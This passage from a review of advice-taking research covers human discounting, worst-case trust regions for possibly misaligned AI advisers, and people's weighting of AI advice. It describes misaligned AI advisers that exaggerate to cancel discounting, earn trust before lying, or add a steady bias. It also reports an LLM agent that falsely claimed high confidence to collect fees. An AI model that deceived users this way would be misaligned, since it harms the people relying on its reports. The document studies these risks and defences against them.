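Here d is the distance in percent and ln is the natural logarithm. The paper gives the last coefficient rounded to 0.002, but the more exact value follows from the location of the peak, at a distance of about 64%. The rise before the peak was statistically reliable in every experiment, but the decline after it was reliable in only three, and not in the pooled data (p = 0.125). The evidence that people give little weight to very near advice is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they give little weight to very distant advice.

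Advice close to a person's own estimate gets a low weight mainly because people ignore it. When the advice in Experiment 1 was 5% away from their first estimate, judges kept that estimate about 80% of the time. Across the experiments, this rate fell quickly with distance and leveled off between roughly 20% and 40%. Schultze and colleagues suggest that judges regard a small difference as no real difference.

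The absolute shift kept growing throughout. The curve gives a rough idea of the size of the effect for a judge whose first estimate is 1,000 kilometers:

| Advice distance | Advice, if higher | Weight of advice | Absolute shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,050 km | 17% | 8 km |
| 20% | 1,200 km | 28% | 57 km |
| 64% | 1,640 km | 33% | 212 km |
| 150% | 2,500 km | 28% | 423 km |

Between the last two rows, the weight falls by 5 percentage points but the absolute shift doubles. Schultze and colleagues found that the absolute shift grew roughly in proportion to distance in the first five experiments and clearly flattened only in Experiment 6. They suggest that Experiment 6 had enough participants to reveal the flattening, but Experiment 4 had slightly more and showed almost none. The shift did not start to fall in any experiment, so the results fit the stimulus-response model better than social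 judgment theory.

A later Chinese study, *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking*, likewise reports that the absolute shift in judges' estimates increased steadily as the advice got further from their initial estimates. The weight they gave the advice peaked at moderate distances only in some conditions, depending on how many external cues they had.

A poor reputation did not make judges especially wary of extreme advice. In Experiment 3, they gave the adviser ranked 78th about 11 percentage points less weight on average than the one ranked 7th, but they weighted the lower-ranked adviser's extreme suggestions almost as heavily as the moderate ones.

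### Is there a limit to exaggeration?

Over the range researchers have tested, more extreme advice moves people more. Discounting at most slows this increase, and often doesn't slow it noticeably. It reduces the effect of the advice by about two-thirds, but an adviser can make up for this by exaggerating more.

Beyond some distance, more extreme advice may stop moving people further. Nobody in the percentage-based experiments saw advice more than two and a half times their own estimate, and a person who thinks two capitals are 1,000 kilometers apart would probably ignore an adviser who said 50,000. If the fitted curve continued past the data, the absolute shift would peak at about 46% of the first estimate, when the advice differed from that estimate by just over 200%. This extrapolation depends on the least certain part of the curve, but it shows that the experiments can't rule out a ceiling.

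A ceiling that far out would not protect people much. An adviser who wants to mislead has good reason to keep the advice plausible, and Schultze and colleagues tested roughly that range because they deliberately kept their advice believable. Even a shift much smaller than 46% could be dangerous if the number is a dose of medicine. The best rule for dealing with a possibly misaligned adviser limits how far any report can move the judge, but ordinary discounting does not seem to work this way. Outright suspicion comes closer, since advice that Jaquiery's participants rated as deceptive moved them little, however far it was from their own estimates.

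### Near advice and confidence

Advice can also affect people without changing their estimates. Schultze and colleagues asked judges to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after the advice. Confidence rose most when the advice was close to the judge's own estimate, even though judges usually left that estimate unchanged. In Experiment 1, the gain in confidence disappeared once the advice was 35% to 40% away from the judge's estimate.

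People's confidence in their judgments seems to depend more on whether advisers agree with them than on whether advisers agree with one another. In an earlier study by Yaniv and two colleagues, judges became more confident when their advisers agreed with one another, but those advisers' estimates were also close to the judge's own. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017) added a condition in which the advisers agreed with one another but not with the judge, and found that confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to the judge's first estimate.

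An AI that benefits from a user's mistake may therefore only need to agree with it. Suppose a judge dates the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser says 1900. She will probably keep her wrong answer and feel surer of it. The weight of advice is then zero, so by the usual measure she has resisted the adviser completely. Schultze and colleagues note that the extra confidence is justified only if the two estimates are independent and neither is badly biased. A chatbot's answer isn't independent if it repeats an opinion the user has already typed in.

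### Advice that people know is worthless

Discounting is not a reliable defense if people can't ignore even advice they know is useless. In *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, a dissertation on the overuse of invalid advice, Schultze (2010) reported the first evidence that they can't. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) told judges in four experiments that the advice was useless. The judges still moved toward it, even when the researchers accounted for any deliberate use.

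They attribute the effect to anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift toward a number a person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. They also found that the drift did not depend on the quality of the advice. Anchoring may explain why a warning or a bad reputation lowers the weight people give advice without bringing it to zero, since a judge who decides not to trust a number has already seen it. Yaniv cites research in which extreme anchors had less effect, in proportion to their distance, than moderate ones, but this is again a relative measure.

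People also learn from worthless feedback when there is no number to act as an anchor. In the main experiment of *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, 204 participants repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one paying out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They never saw whether they had really won, only what one of three computerized sources reported. The researchers explained beforehand that one source was always accurate, one was accurate 75% of the time and one 50% of the time. Participants earned a bonus based on their true winnings.

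A source that lies half the time about whether a choice won or lost is no more informative than a coin flip, so the right response is to ignore it. Participants learned much less from this source, about a sixth as much as from the truthful source, by one estimate. But they were still about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after it reported a win than after it reported a loss, which made their choices less accurate. The researchers had not told them that lying half the time makes a source useless, and some may not have worked it out. The effect appeared in only one of the study's two experiments.

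When a source that sometimes lied reported a win, participants became more likely to choose that machine again, but when it reported a loss, they showed no clear sign of learning from it. People may believe good news about their own choices and dismiss bad news as a lie, although a habit of repeating choices could account for part of the pattern. Participants also learned more from the truthful source if the previous report about the same pair of machines had come from the worthless source, which lied half the time.

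## What is the best rule when an adviser may be misaligned?

An adviser who knows exactly how much a judge discounts advice can exaggerate just enough to cancel the discount. If the judge always moves a fraction w of the way from her first estimate toward the advice, an adviser who wants to shift her estimate by D gives advice that is D/w away from it. If she cuts w from 0.4 to 0.1, an adviser who wants to raise her estimate by 20 recommends raising it by 200 instead of 50, and her final estimate is the same. A constant discount that the adviser knows therefore doesn't limit the harm.

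*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reaches the same result in a model of an adviser that tries to steer a judge to a target. If the judge consults nobody else, the adviser's best recommendation offsets her discounting and brings her exactly to the target, whatever weight she gives it. The target can also be the truth, so a well-meaning adviser that knows about discounting has the same reason to exaggerate. Discounting reduces the influence only of an adviser that simply reports what it believes.

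But the adviser has to know the weight to exaggerate by the right amount. In the same model, the judge sometimes asks a personal AI for a second opinion, and the adviser can't tell when. Suppose she asks half the time, and the personal AI then has as much influence as the adviser and her own opinion combined. The adviser typically misses its target by about a third of the distance between that target and the personal AI's recommendation. Exaggeration also works badly on people who either adopt advice or ignore it. If 30% adopt it and 70% ignore it, the mean weight is 0.3, but advice at a distance of D/0.3 moves the adopters more than three times as far as intended and doesn't move anyone else.

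Discounting does limit the harm when the scale has fixed ends. An adviser can't report a probability above 100%, so a judge who starts at 50% and moves 30% of the way toward the advice will never go above 65%. But discounting also weakens honest advice. If an honest adviser reports 60%, the judge moves only to 53%. A better rule would keep the 65% cap but let the judge accept the 60% in full.

### A rule for the worst case

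Dworczak and Smolin (2026) derive such a rule in *Robust Trust*. In their model, a judge must act without knowing which of N possible states of the world is true, for instance whether a patient is ill. She has some evidence of her own. The adviser has different evidence and reports how probable it considers each state. With probability a, the alignment probability, the adviser reports its belief truthfully. Otherwise it is misaligned and can report anything. The judge knows a, but not which kind of adviser she has.

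She chooses the rule that maximizes

a × (expected payoff from truthful reports) + (1 − a) × (expected payoff from the most damaging reports)

Dworczak and Smolin use the worst case because the judge can't rule out any particular behavior by a misaligned AI, not because they assume it wants to hurt anyone. A rule that guarantees her a certain payoff against the most damaging reports guarantees at least that much against all others.

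Every optimal rule is provably equivalent to one with a trust region, the range of reports a judge takes at face value. If a report falls inside the region, she combines it with her own evidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. If it falls outside, she acts as though the adviser had reported the closest belief on the region's edge. The closest belief is the trusted one that would reduce her payoff least if she acted on it and the report were true.

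With only two states, a report is a single probability m and the trust region is an interval. The judge then acts on

g(m) = low, if m is below low
g(m) = m, if m is between low and high
g(m) = high, if m is above high

This is called clipping. The interval always contains the prior, which is the probability the judge would give before she or the adviser looked at the case.

Trusting a wider range of reports lets the judge use more of what an aligned adviser knows, but also lets a misaligned adviser mislead her further. This tradeoff is worst for extreme reports. An honest adviser is seldom that sure, whereas the most damaging lie always moves the judge to the end of her trusted range opposite what the adviser believes is true. If she trusted reports of 99%, she would gain a little from the rare honest ones and risk a much larger loss from every lie.

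The rule's main advantage over a constant discount is that it doesn't need to be secret, because the worst case already allows for an adviser who knows the rule and plans around it. Dworczak and Smolin also show that, under mild technical conditions, the judge could not guarantee herself a better result even if she learned the misaligned adviser's strategy before choosing her own.

### A worked example

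Dworczak and Smolin apply the rule to a doctor who has interviewed a patient and must decide whether to order more tests. An AI has read the patient's X-ray. In the simplest version, half of such patients are ill, and ordering more tests for a healthy patient is as bad as not ordering them for an ill one. The doctor's evidence, on its own, is equally likely to point to a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of illness, and so is the AI's.

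The trust region is then symmetric around 50%, and if a is above 0.5 it extends in each direction by

half-width = 0.5 × (1 − √(1 + a − 2a²)) / a

| Alignment probability | Trust region | A report of 60% counts as | A report of 99% counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 36% to 64% | 60% | 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 60% | 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 60% | 92% |

In this example, acting on the wrong belief lowers the doctor's chance of a correct decision by the square of the error. If the AI's true estimate of the chance of illness is 80% and she acts as though it had said 50%, her chance falls by 0.3², or 9 percentage points. If she slightly widens a region of half-width h, her gain from truthful reports is proportional to a × (0.5 − h)², and her loss from the worst lies is proportional to (1 − a) × (0.25 + h). The formula for the best half-width comes from setting these two equal.

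At h = 0, the gain exceeds the loss only if a is above 0.5, so she should ignore the AI when a is lower. As h approaches 0.5, the gain shrinks to zero while the loss keeps growing. This is why even a 1% chance of misalignment lowers a report of 99% to 92%.

The edge of the region is also the average chance of illness among patients whose reports fall beyond it. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients and the alignment probability is 90%. The AI reports truthfully on 900 of them, and about 215 of those reports are above 76%. These 215 patients have an 88% chance of being ill on average. The AI is misaligned in the other 100 cases. In half of these, it believes the patient is probably healthy, with a 25% chance of illness on average, so it gives a high number. The doctor therefore receives about 265 high reports, 215 honest and 50 false, and the average chance of illness among these patients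 is 76%, which is the value the rule gives them.

Treating 99% and 80% alike can make sense even though an honest 99% means more, because a misaligned AI that understood this difference would tell more of its lies at 99%. In the strategy that holds the doctor to her guaranteed payoff, lies are about six times as common at 99% as at 80%, which makes the two reports equally informative.

Clipping also prevents the AI from determining the doctor's decision alone. If the AI has a 75% chance of being aligned, its report of 99% counts as 64%, so the doctor orders tests unless her own evidence puts the chance of illness below 36%. Dworczak and Smolin point out that hospitals often use imaging AI in a similar way, as a second reader or to decide which scans to look at first.

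The region need not be symmetric. If missing an illness is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the region shifts upward, and the doctor trusts high reports further and low reports less. This is because she already leans toward testing. Once illness looks likely, a somewhat higher number changes few of her decisions, so a falsely high number does less damage.

### How much alignment is enough?

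When there are only two possible states, the adviser is guaranteed to be useful only if it is aligned more than half the time. Otherwise, it can make its reports worthless, like those of the slot-machine source that lied half the time.

An adviser can be much less reliable and still be useful when there are more possible states. Suppose a patient has one of five equally likely diseases, and an AI knows which one. If the AI tells the truth 20% of the time and spreads its lies evenly over the other four diseases, its advice is worthless, because all five remain equally likely whatever it says. If it tells the truth 30% of the time, a doctor who treats the disease it names is right 30% of the time, however it lies, compared with 20% if she guesses.

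Dworczak and Smolin prove that the minimal alignment probability, above which advice is worth having, always lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of possible states. The lower figure applies when the adviser's evidence can separate all N states, but some advisers need to be aligned more than half the time even when there are many states. The judge's options also have to be varied enough for a small change in her beliefs to affect her choice.

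This last condition fails in a common situation, a yes-or-no choice by somebody with no evidence of her own. The best rule is then almost always to trust every report or none. To see why, take a person deciding whether to invest in funds that an AI has assessed. Half of the funds will gain $300 and half will lose $100 (the figures are invented). If she follows an aligned AI, she buys only the good funds and earns $150 per fund assessed. If she follows the worst misaligned AI, she buys only the bad ones and loses $50. If she ignores the AI, she buys everything and earns $100. Following the AI is better only if

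150a − 50(1 − a) > 100

which means that a must be above 75%. In general, let G be the expected gain from the cases where "yes" is better than "no", and L the expected loss from the cases where it is worse. The threshold is the larger of the two divided by their sum, here 150/200. It can't be lower than one half.

Clipping does not help this investor, because she buys the fund whether the AI reports a 60% or a 99% chance of a gain. A misaligned AI can therefore get her to buy without exaggerating. The doctor also chooses between two actions, but her own evidence varies from patient to patient, so a report of 64% changes fewer of her decisions than a report of 99%. Partial trust requires other information to weigh against the advice, so someone who knows nothing else about a fund can only follow or ignore a chatbot's advice on whether to buy it.

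### How human discounting differs

The trust region and egocentric discounting both reduce the influence of advice, but in nearly opposite cases. The optimal rule gives moderate reports their full weight, and once a report is past the edge of the region, making it more extreme has no additional effect. People instead discount advice most when it is close to their own opinion, and they keep moving further as it becomes more extreme.

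People also discount advice that differs from their own opinion, whereas the trust region is centered on the prior. Suppose the doctor's interview has left her 90% sure that the patient is ill, and the alignment probability is again 90%. If the AI reports 30%, she strongly disagrees, but the report is inside the trust region, so she takes it at face value and drops to 79%. If the AI reports 99%, it agrees with her, but she clips the report to 76% and rises to 97% instead of 99.9%. An egocentric judge would discount the first report and accept the second. Because advice close to their own opinion makes people more confident even when it is wrong, some caution toward an AI that agrees is useful, and ordinary discounting doesn't provide it.

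The judge in Dworczak and Smolin's model also never gains by overweighting her own evidence, so she applies all her caution to how she interprets the report. She would never reveal her evidence to the AI, since a misaligned adviser could use it to work out where she is easiest to sway. People do the opposite when they tell a chatbot what they think before asking for its opinion.

Extreme-belief aversion, people's reluctance to hold beliefs near 0% or 100%, is closer to the optimal rule than underweighting advice is. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that their result could justify it. Someone with this habit accepts moderate claims but resists near-certain ones, whoever makes them.

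Still, clipping and discounting can differ little in practice. If the doctor averages the AI's probability with her own, giving each a weight of 0.5, and orders tests when the result is above 50%, she makes the same decisions as she would with Bayes' rule. In this example, a weight of 0.5 is therefore full trust, and a doctor who discounts the AI's advice gives it a lower weight. The table shows how often each rule leads to the right decision if a misaligned AI always sends the most damaging report. The last column uses 0.39, the average weight of advice that Bailey and colleagues found.

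| Alignment probability | Ignore the AI | Trust every report | Clip to the trust region | Give the AI a weight of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.0% | 68.8% | 76.7% | 73.9% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 79.7% | 78.9% |
| 99% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 81.9% |

At an alignment probability of 90%, the typical human weight does better than full trust and nearly as well as the optimal rule. The best fixed weight is 0.385 at that probability, but 0.20 at 75% and 0.49 at 99%. People don't calculate their weight this way, so its good performance at 90% is a coincidence. Still, moderate discounting can be a decent defense under the right conditions.

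Those conditions are fairly narrow. The AI here is no better informed than the doctor, and a more accurate one would deserve more weight when it was honest. The answer is also a probability, whose fixed ends stop the adviser from exaggerating without limit. If the doctor were asking for a dose in milligrams and the AI knew her weight, the D/w calculation would apply and a fixed weight would guarantee her nothing. (How often an AI must mislead before discounting a numerical estimate breaks even depends on the size of the errors, and comes up with the costs of discounting.)

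Limiting the influence of extremes also works when a judge has several advisers. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) examines how to combine experts' reports when some experts may be adversarial. The best method for minimizing absolute error is a truncated mean, which discards the most extreme reports and averages the rest. Yaniv and Milyavsky's students instead dropped the opinions furthest from their own.

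### An unknown and changing alignment probability

The doctor needs to know the alignment probability, but nobody can look it up for a chatbot. She can overestimate it moderately and still benefit from the AI. If she uses the region for 90%, from 24% to 76%, she does better than she would without the AI as long as the true figure is above about 73%. But if she believes the figure is 99% and it is really 75%, her guaranteed accuracy falls to 71.6%, which is worse than ignoring the AI and 5 points below the best she could do. The opposite mistake, using the region for 75% when the true figure is 99%, loses her less than 3 points, so a narrower region is safer when the alignment probability is uncertain.

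She might hope to learn the probability from experience. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) study a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The learner sees the results an expert gets, but not the expert's choices. At each step it learns from either the expert's result or its own, whichever should reveal more about the best option. They also propose ways for the learner to infer when to trust the expert, in case the expert is incompetent or compromised.

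A good record is weaker evidence that an adviser is trustworthy if the adviser has a reason to build one. In the trust-region model, the adviser reports only once, so it has no reputation to protect or exploit. A misaligned AI that advised repeatedly could report honestly on small matters until the judge widened her trust region, and then lie about an important one.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyzes repeated advice from an adviser that cares about its fees. For each task, an AI agent reports high or low confidence that it will succeed. The user then either pays it to do the task or does the work herself at a higher cost. Some agents are honest and others are strategic, and their ability varies, but the user doesn't know which kind she has. If she doesn't hire the agent, she never learns whether it would have succeeded.

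They prove that in a version with two rounds, honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium (a pattern of behavior from which neither side would gain by departing). If the user believed that every report was honest, she would attribute a failure to bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence in a task it expected to fail, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

Arghal and colleagues then put a large language model in the agent's role and told the model its true probability of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By their calculation, its reporting destroyed 68% of the value the user could have gained from delegating. A user who understood the agent's strategy could recover less than a third of that loss, because the rest came from information missing from the reports. Clipping also can't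 restore the information an honest report would have contained, though it can stop a judge from overreacting to a corrupted one.

### Biased advisers

The worst case may also be a poor description of how AI advisers mislead. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as advisers whose interests differed from the user's. The models revealed nearly everything they knew but added a constant upward offset, which grew with their bias. They could report more strategically, but did so only when asked.

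A trust region gives little protection against a small, steady bias. If the AI adds 10 percentage points to every report, an honest 55% becomes 65%, which is inside the region for an alignment probability of 90%, so the judge accepts it in full. She could subtract the offset and lose nothing if she knew it. Otherwise, ordinary discounting reduces its effect, since a judge who moves 39% of the way toward the advice takes in only 39% of the offset. The D/w argument doesn't apply here because the AI adds the same amount whatever the judge does, and so isn't compensating for her discount.

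Discounting therefore works best against an adviser that is biased but doesn't adapt, and worst against one that learns how its users respond. *Truthful AI Advisors* suggests that language models behave more like the first kind by default. That could change if a developer trained a model on what users do after reading its advice, because the training would reward exaggeration even if no one intended it to.

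### When the AI makes the decision

The guarantee holds only if a person has the final say, because a judge can clip a recommendation but not an action that an AI agent has already taken. For such agents, Dworczak and Smolin propose setting an approved range in advance. The AI could act freely within that range, and any more extreme action would either be replaced by the nearest approved one or go to a person for review. They stress that the rule must be set before the recommendation arrives, because a judge who decides case by case how far to trust the AI has no guarantee.

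Another approach is to restrict the information the AI gets. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a designer who uses an AI to decide which patients should get a risky treatment. The designer knows that the treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the other 60%, and gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so this false report matches the statistics the designer knows. The designer therefore treats the whole larger group and harms every patient in it.

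Checking an AI's claims against established data is therefore not enough. It is safer to give the AI only attributes that single out a small part of the population. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI can distinguish only a particular 1% from everyone else, it can cause at most 1% of patients to be treated wrongly.

In a revised version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), the AI chooses which patients to treat, but the designer fixes how many. If the AI can use fully informative data, any gain in the best case worsens the worst case by the same amount. Restricting the data can improve this tradeoff. Suppose the treatment helps four patients in nine, and each success counts as 1 and each failure as −1. With unrestricted data and a quota of four-ninths of the patients, the payoff ranges from −4/9 to +4/9. If the designer instead uses data that can never identify a group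 in which fewer than a third would benefit, and cuts the quota to one-sixth, the payoff is 1/6 in the best case, where all the treated patients benefit, and −1/18 in the worst case, where a third of them do.

A designer who gradually accepts more risk should first let the AI decide for groups of patients in which the treatment is about as likely to help as to harm. In groups where the treatment nearly always helps or nearly always harms, the designer already knows what to do with most patients, so even an aligned AI could improve few decisions.

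## Do people discount AI advice as much as human advice?

The weight of 0.39 in the doctor example comes from experiments in which the adviser was usually another person, so it may not apply to an AI. On questions with a factual answer, people generally discount advice less when they think it came from a machine, and in one experiment they hardly discounted ChatGPT's advice at all. They tend to be warier of machines when a decision is personal or when they have seen the machine make mistakes. Many of the studies that seem to contradict each other measured different things.

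### Algorithm aversion

Algorithms often predict better than people do. One meta-analysis of 136 studies found that algorithms forecast human health and behavior about 10% more accurately. Yet people often prefer a human forecaster, and *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examines why.

In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They predicted how well real students had done relative to their classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. In a practice stage, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on the next ten students, at $1 for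 each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 2,367 participants in total, a model made more accurate forecasts than people did. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely than those who hadn't to choose it over their own forecasts or another participant's, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. For example, a driver may forgive themselves for picking a slow route but stop trusting a GPS that does the same.

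This reaction offers limited defense against a bad adviser because it begins only when the judge learns the right answer. Participants in these studies saw the answer within seconds, but someone who asks a chatbot about a pension may wait decades for it. The reaction also turned people away from the better forecaster. Participants had to pick one forecaster for all ten students, so their choice doesn't show how much weight they would have given the model's predictions if they could have combined them with their own.

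### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured this directly in *Algorithm appreciation*. Using the judge-advisor system, they gave everyone the same advice and changed only the label. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and only a pound off. Some participants read that the estimate was the average of other people's guesses, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. The weight of advice was 0.30 with the human label and 0.45 with the algorithm label.

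Logg and colleagues found similar gaps when people predicted the chart positions of songs (a weight of 0.21 for human advice against 0.37 for an algorithm's) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.26 against 0.38). They also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result. On average, the researchers expected human advice to get 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but it got 11 points less.

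Professional experience made people less receptive to advice. In another experiment, 70 US national security professionals and 301 online participants guessed the same person's weight and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. The professionals heavily discounted all the advice, however it was labeled. One of the three forecasts they received as advice was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyberattack, and the sanctions were imposed. Even so, the professionals who received advice labeled as an algorithm's made less accurate forecasts than the amateurs who received the same advice.

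People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still discount it much more heavily. Logg and colleagues told another 671 people that their advice came either from one randomly chosen participant or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 participants. They gave the single participant's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34. Advice from one peer should get a weight of about 0.5, so they underweighted it by about 0.26. If people's errors are independent, an average of 314 estimates has 1/314 of the error variance of a single one, and the variance formula gives it a weight of 314/315, or nearly 1. On that assumption, they underweighted the algorithm's advice by about 0.66.

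### Why the results differ

Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that, in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. The two papers' findings are therefore consistent about people's first reaction to an algorithm, but only Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happens after it errs.

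The results also depend on whether the alternative to the algorithm is another person's judgment or one's own. Logg and colleagues repeated one of the earlier tasks, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, with 403 people who had no information about anyone's past accuracy. When choosing between the algorithm and another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Participants were equally confident in the algorithm either way, but more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore an ordinary preference for one's own opinion, which would lead people to discount human advice too.

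The type of task probably also matters. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, movies and jokes to a computer's, and were more willing to have an operation if a doctor rather than a computer recommended it. These preferences may be sensible, since friends know a person's taste and doctors have expertise that an unfamiliar program may lack. The preferences show algorithm aversion only if the human's advice is no better than the computer's.

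### Preferences across hundreds of studies

*AI aversion or appreciation?*, a 2025 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, tries to predict whether people will prefer AI or humans from two features of a task. It combines 442 effect sizes from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. Coders rated how capable people think AI is at each task, compared with humans, and how much the task seems to need personal treatment. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, though the effect was fairly small (d = 0.27, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Otherwise they moderately preferred humans (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and estimating when a painting was made.

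These two features leave much of the variation between studies unexplained. In one analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the average for the tasks that favor AI was again 0.27, but the range expected to contain 80% of similar studies ran from −0.14 to 0.67. So a new study of such a task could easily find that people preferred humans.

Other recent meta-analyses found a mild preference for humans overall. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average effect of −0.21 across 440 effect sizes and 76,142 participants, but argue that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 468 effect sizes and found that customers responded less favorably to AI agents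 than to humans on average.

People may also rate AI advice highly without being willing to act on it. In the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing*, Jin, Yang and colleagues found no significant preference between human and AI content among bystanders, who only evaluate advice. Decision-makers, who must accept or reject it, generally preferred human advice, though less strongly when the decision had little personal relevance. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* gives the example of a health plan, which people rate just as highly when it comes from an AI but are more likely to adopt when it comes from a person. The *Psychological Bulletin* review similarly found that the preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behavior.

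None of these averages can be converted into a weight of advice, because they combine ratings of trust, fairness and satisfaction with choices between advisers. Many also come from studies of older technology. The *Psychological Bulletin* review includes no article published after 2022, so it provides almost no evidence about people who use chatbots every day.

### Weights for language models and other AI advisers

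*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) tested advice from an actual language model. At the University of Osaka, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by an older language model, and some begun by a person and finished by the model. The students estimated the percentage of each article that a person had written, received an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student, and then answered again. Their pay depended on their accuracy.

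Students gave ChatGPT's estimates an average weight of 0.59 and other students' estimates 0.33. Yet ChatGPT was hardly more accurate, with an average error of 27.9 percentage points, compared with 28.1 for the student advisers and 29.7 for the students it advised. If the squares of these errors are used as variances, the best weight for ChatGPT's estimates was about 0.53. The students therefore gave ChatGPT slightly too much weight, if anything, while they discounted one another's estimates as people usually do.

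Fu and Hanaki ran more sessions in 2025, with 133 different students. This time the students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for advice from students in earlier sessions and 0.55 for advice from linguistics experts. The experts' estimates were a little less accurate than ChatGPT's, although nobody had paid the experts for accuracy. The 2025 students used ChatGPT much more often than the earlier ones, and Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about its ability to detect AI writing had changed. The researchers had also moved a questionnaire from the end to the beginning, so the two groups aren't perfectly comparable.

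Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025), in *Seeing Things Differently*, had 275 participants estimate the number of objects in a picture of a jar, then showed them an adviser's estimate and the angle from which the adviser had viewed the jar. The angle varied, which matters because flat disks are easiest to count from the side and upright cylinders from above. The researchers told 75 participants that the adviser was an AI, but all the estimates came from people. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.46 to 0.49 when it was labeled as AI, depending on the objects, and 0.38 to 0.39 when it was labeled as human.

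Participants gave advice more weight when the adviser had the better view, regardless of how the adviser was labeled. This was sensible, since the weight depended on what the adviser could know. But they still generally gave advice less weight than would have been best in hindsight, especially when the adviser was human. Chatbot users also seldom have such a clear sign of whether the AI is well placed to answer.

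The table compares the weights in these experiments.

| Task | Advice from people | Advice from an algorithm or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The same photograph, in a later experiment | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Chart positions of songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Visual estimate, with one peer or an algorithm using 314 people's estimates | 0.24 | 0.34 |
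| Number of objects in a jar | 0.38 to 0.39 | 0.46 to 0.49 |
| Human-written share of news articles, 2023–24 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Human-written share of news articles, 2025 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The simple averages are about 0.30 for people and 0.45 for machines. The gap ranges from 7 to 27 points, always in the machine's favor. However, Fu and Hanaki cite an experiment on numerical estimates by Zheng and colleagues (2025) that found no general tendency to rely more on AI than on peers.

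The dot-motion experiments by Zonca and colleagues had no human advisers for comparison, but participants gave artificial advisers a weight of 36%, close to the 37% that Bailey and colleagues found for neutral advisers in general. The seven advisers differed in competence and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Some were overconfident, some were too cautious, and one resembled the participant. According to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), participants did not adjust enough for these differences, and they fell furthest short of the best possible performance when they had the best advisers.

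Zonca and colleagues identify two causes, the usual bias toward one's own judgment and a difficulty in applying general knowledge about an adviser to a particular case. For example, someone may accept that the adviser usually knows more but decide that this question is an exception. A person who reasons this way can sincerely call an AI more competent and still overrule it most of the time.

### Trust without a change in behavior

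Maier and colleagues found a large gap between what people thought of an AI adviser and what they did after talking to it. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and the rest decided without a chat. The experiment used no deception, and the final sample was 572 people, including those who served as advisers.

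Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy (d = 0.92), rational and convincing than the human advisers. These differences are large, well above the averages in the meta-analyses. But there was no statistically significant difference in average donations between people who talked to the AI (£25.80), people who talked to a person (£28.30) and people who received no advice (£30.40).

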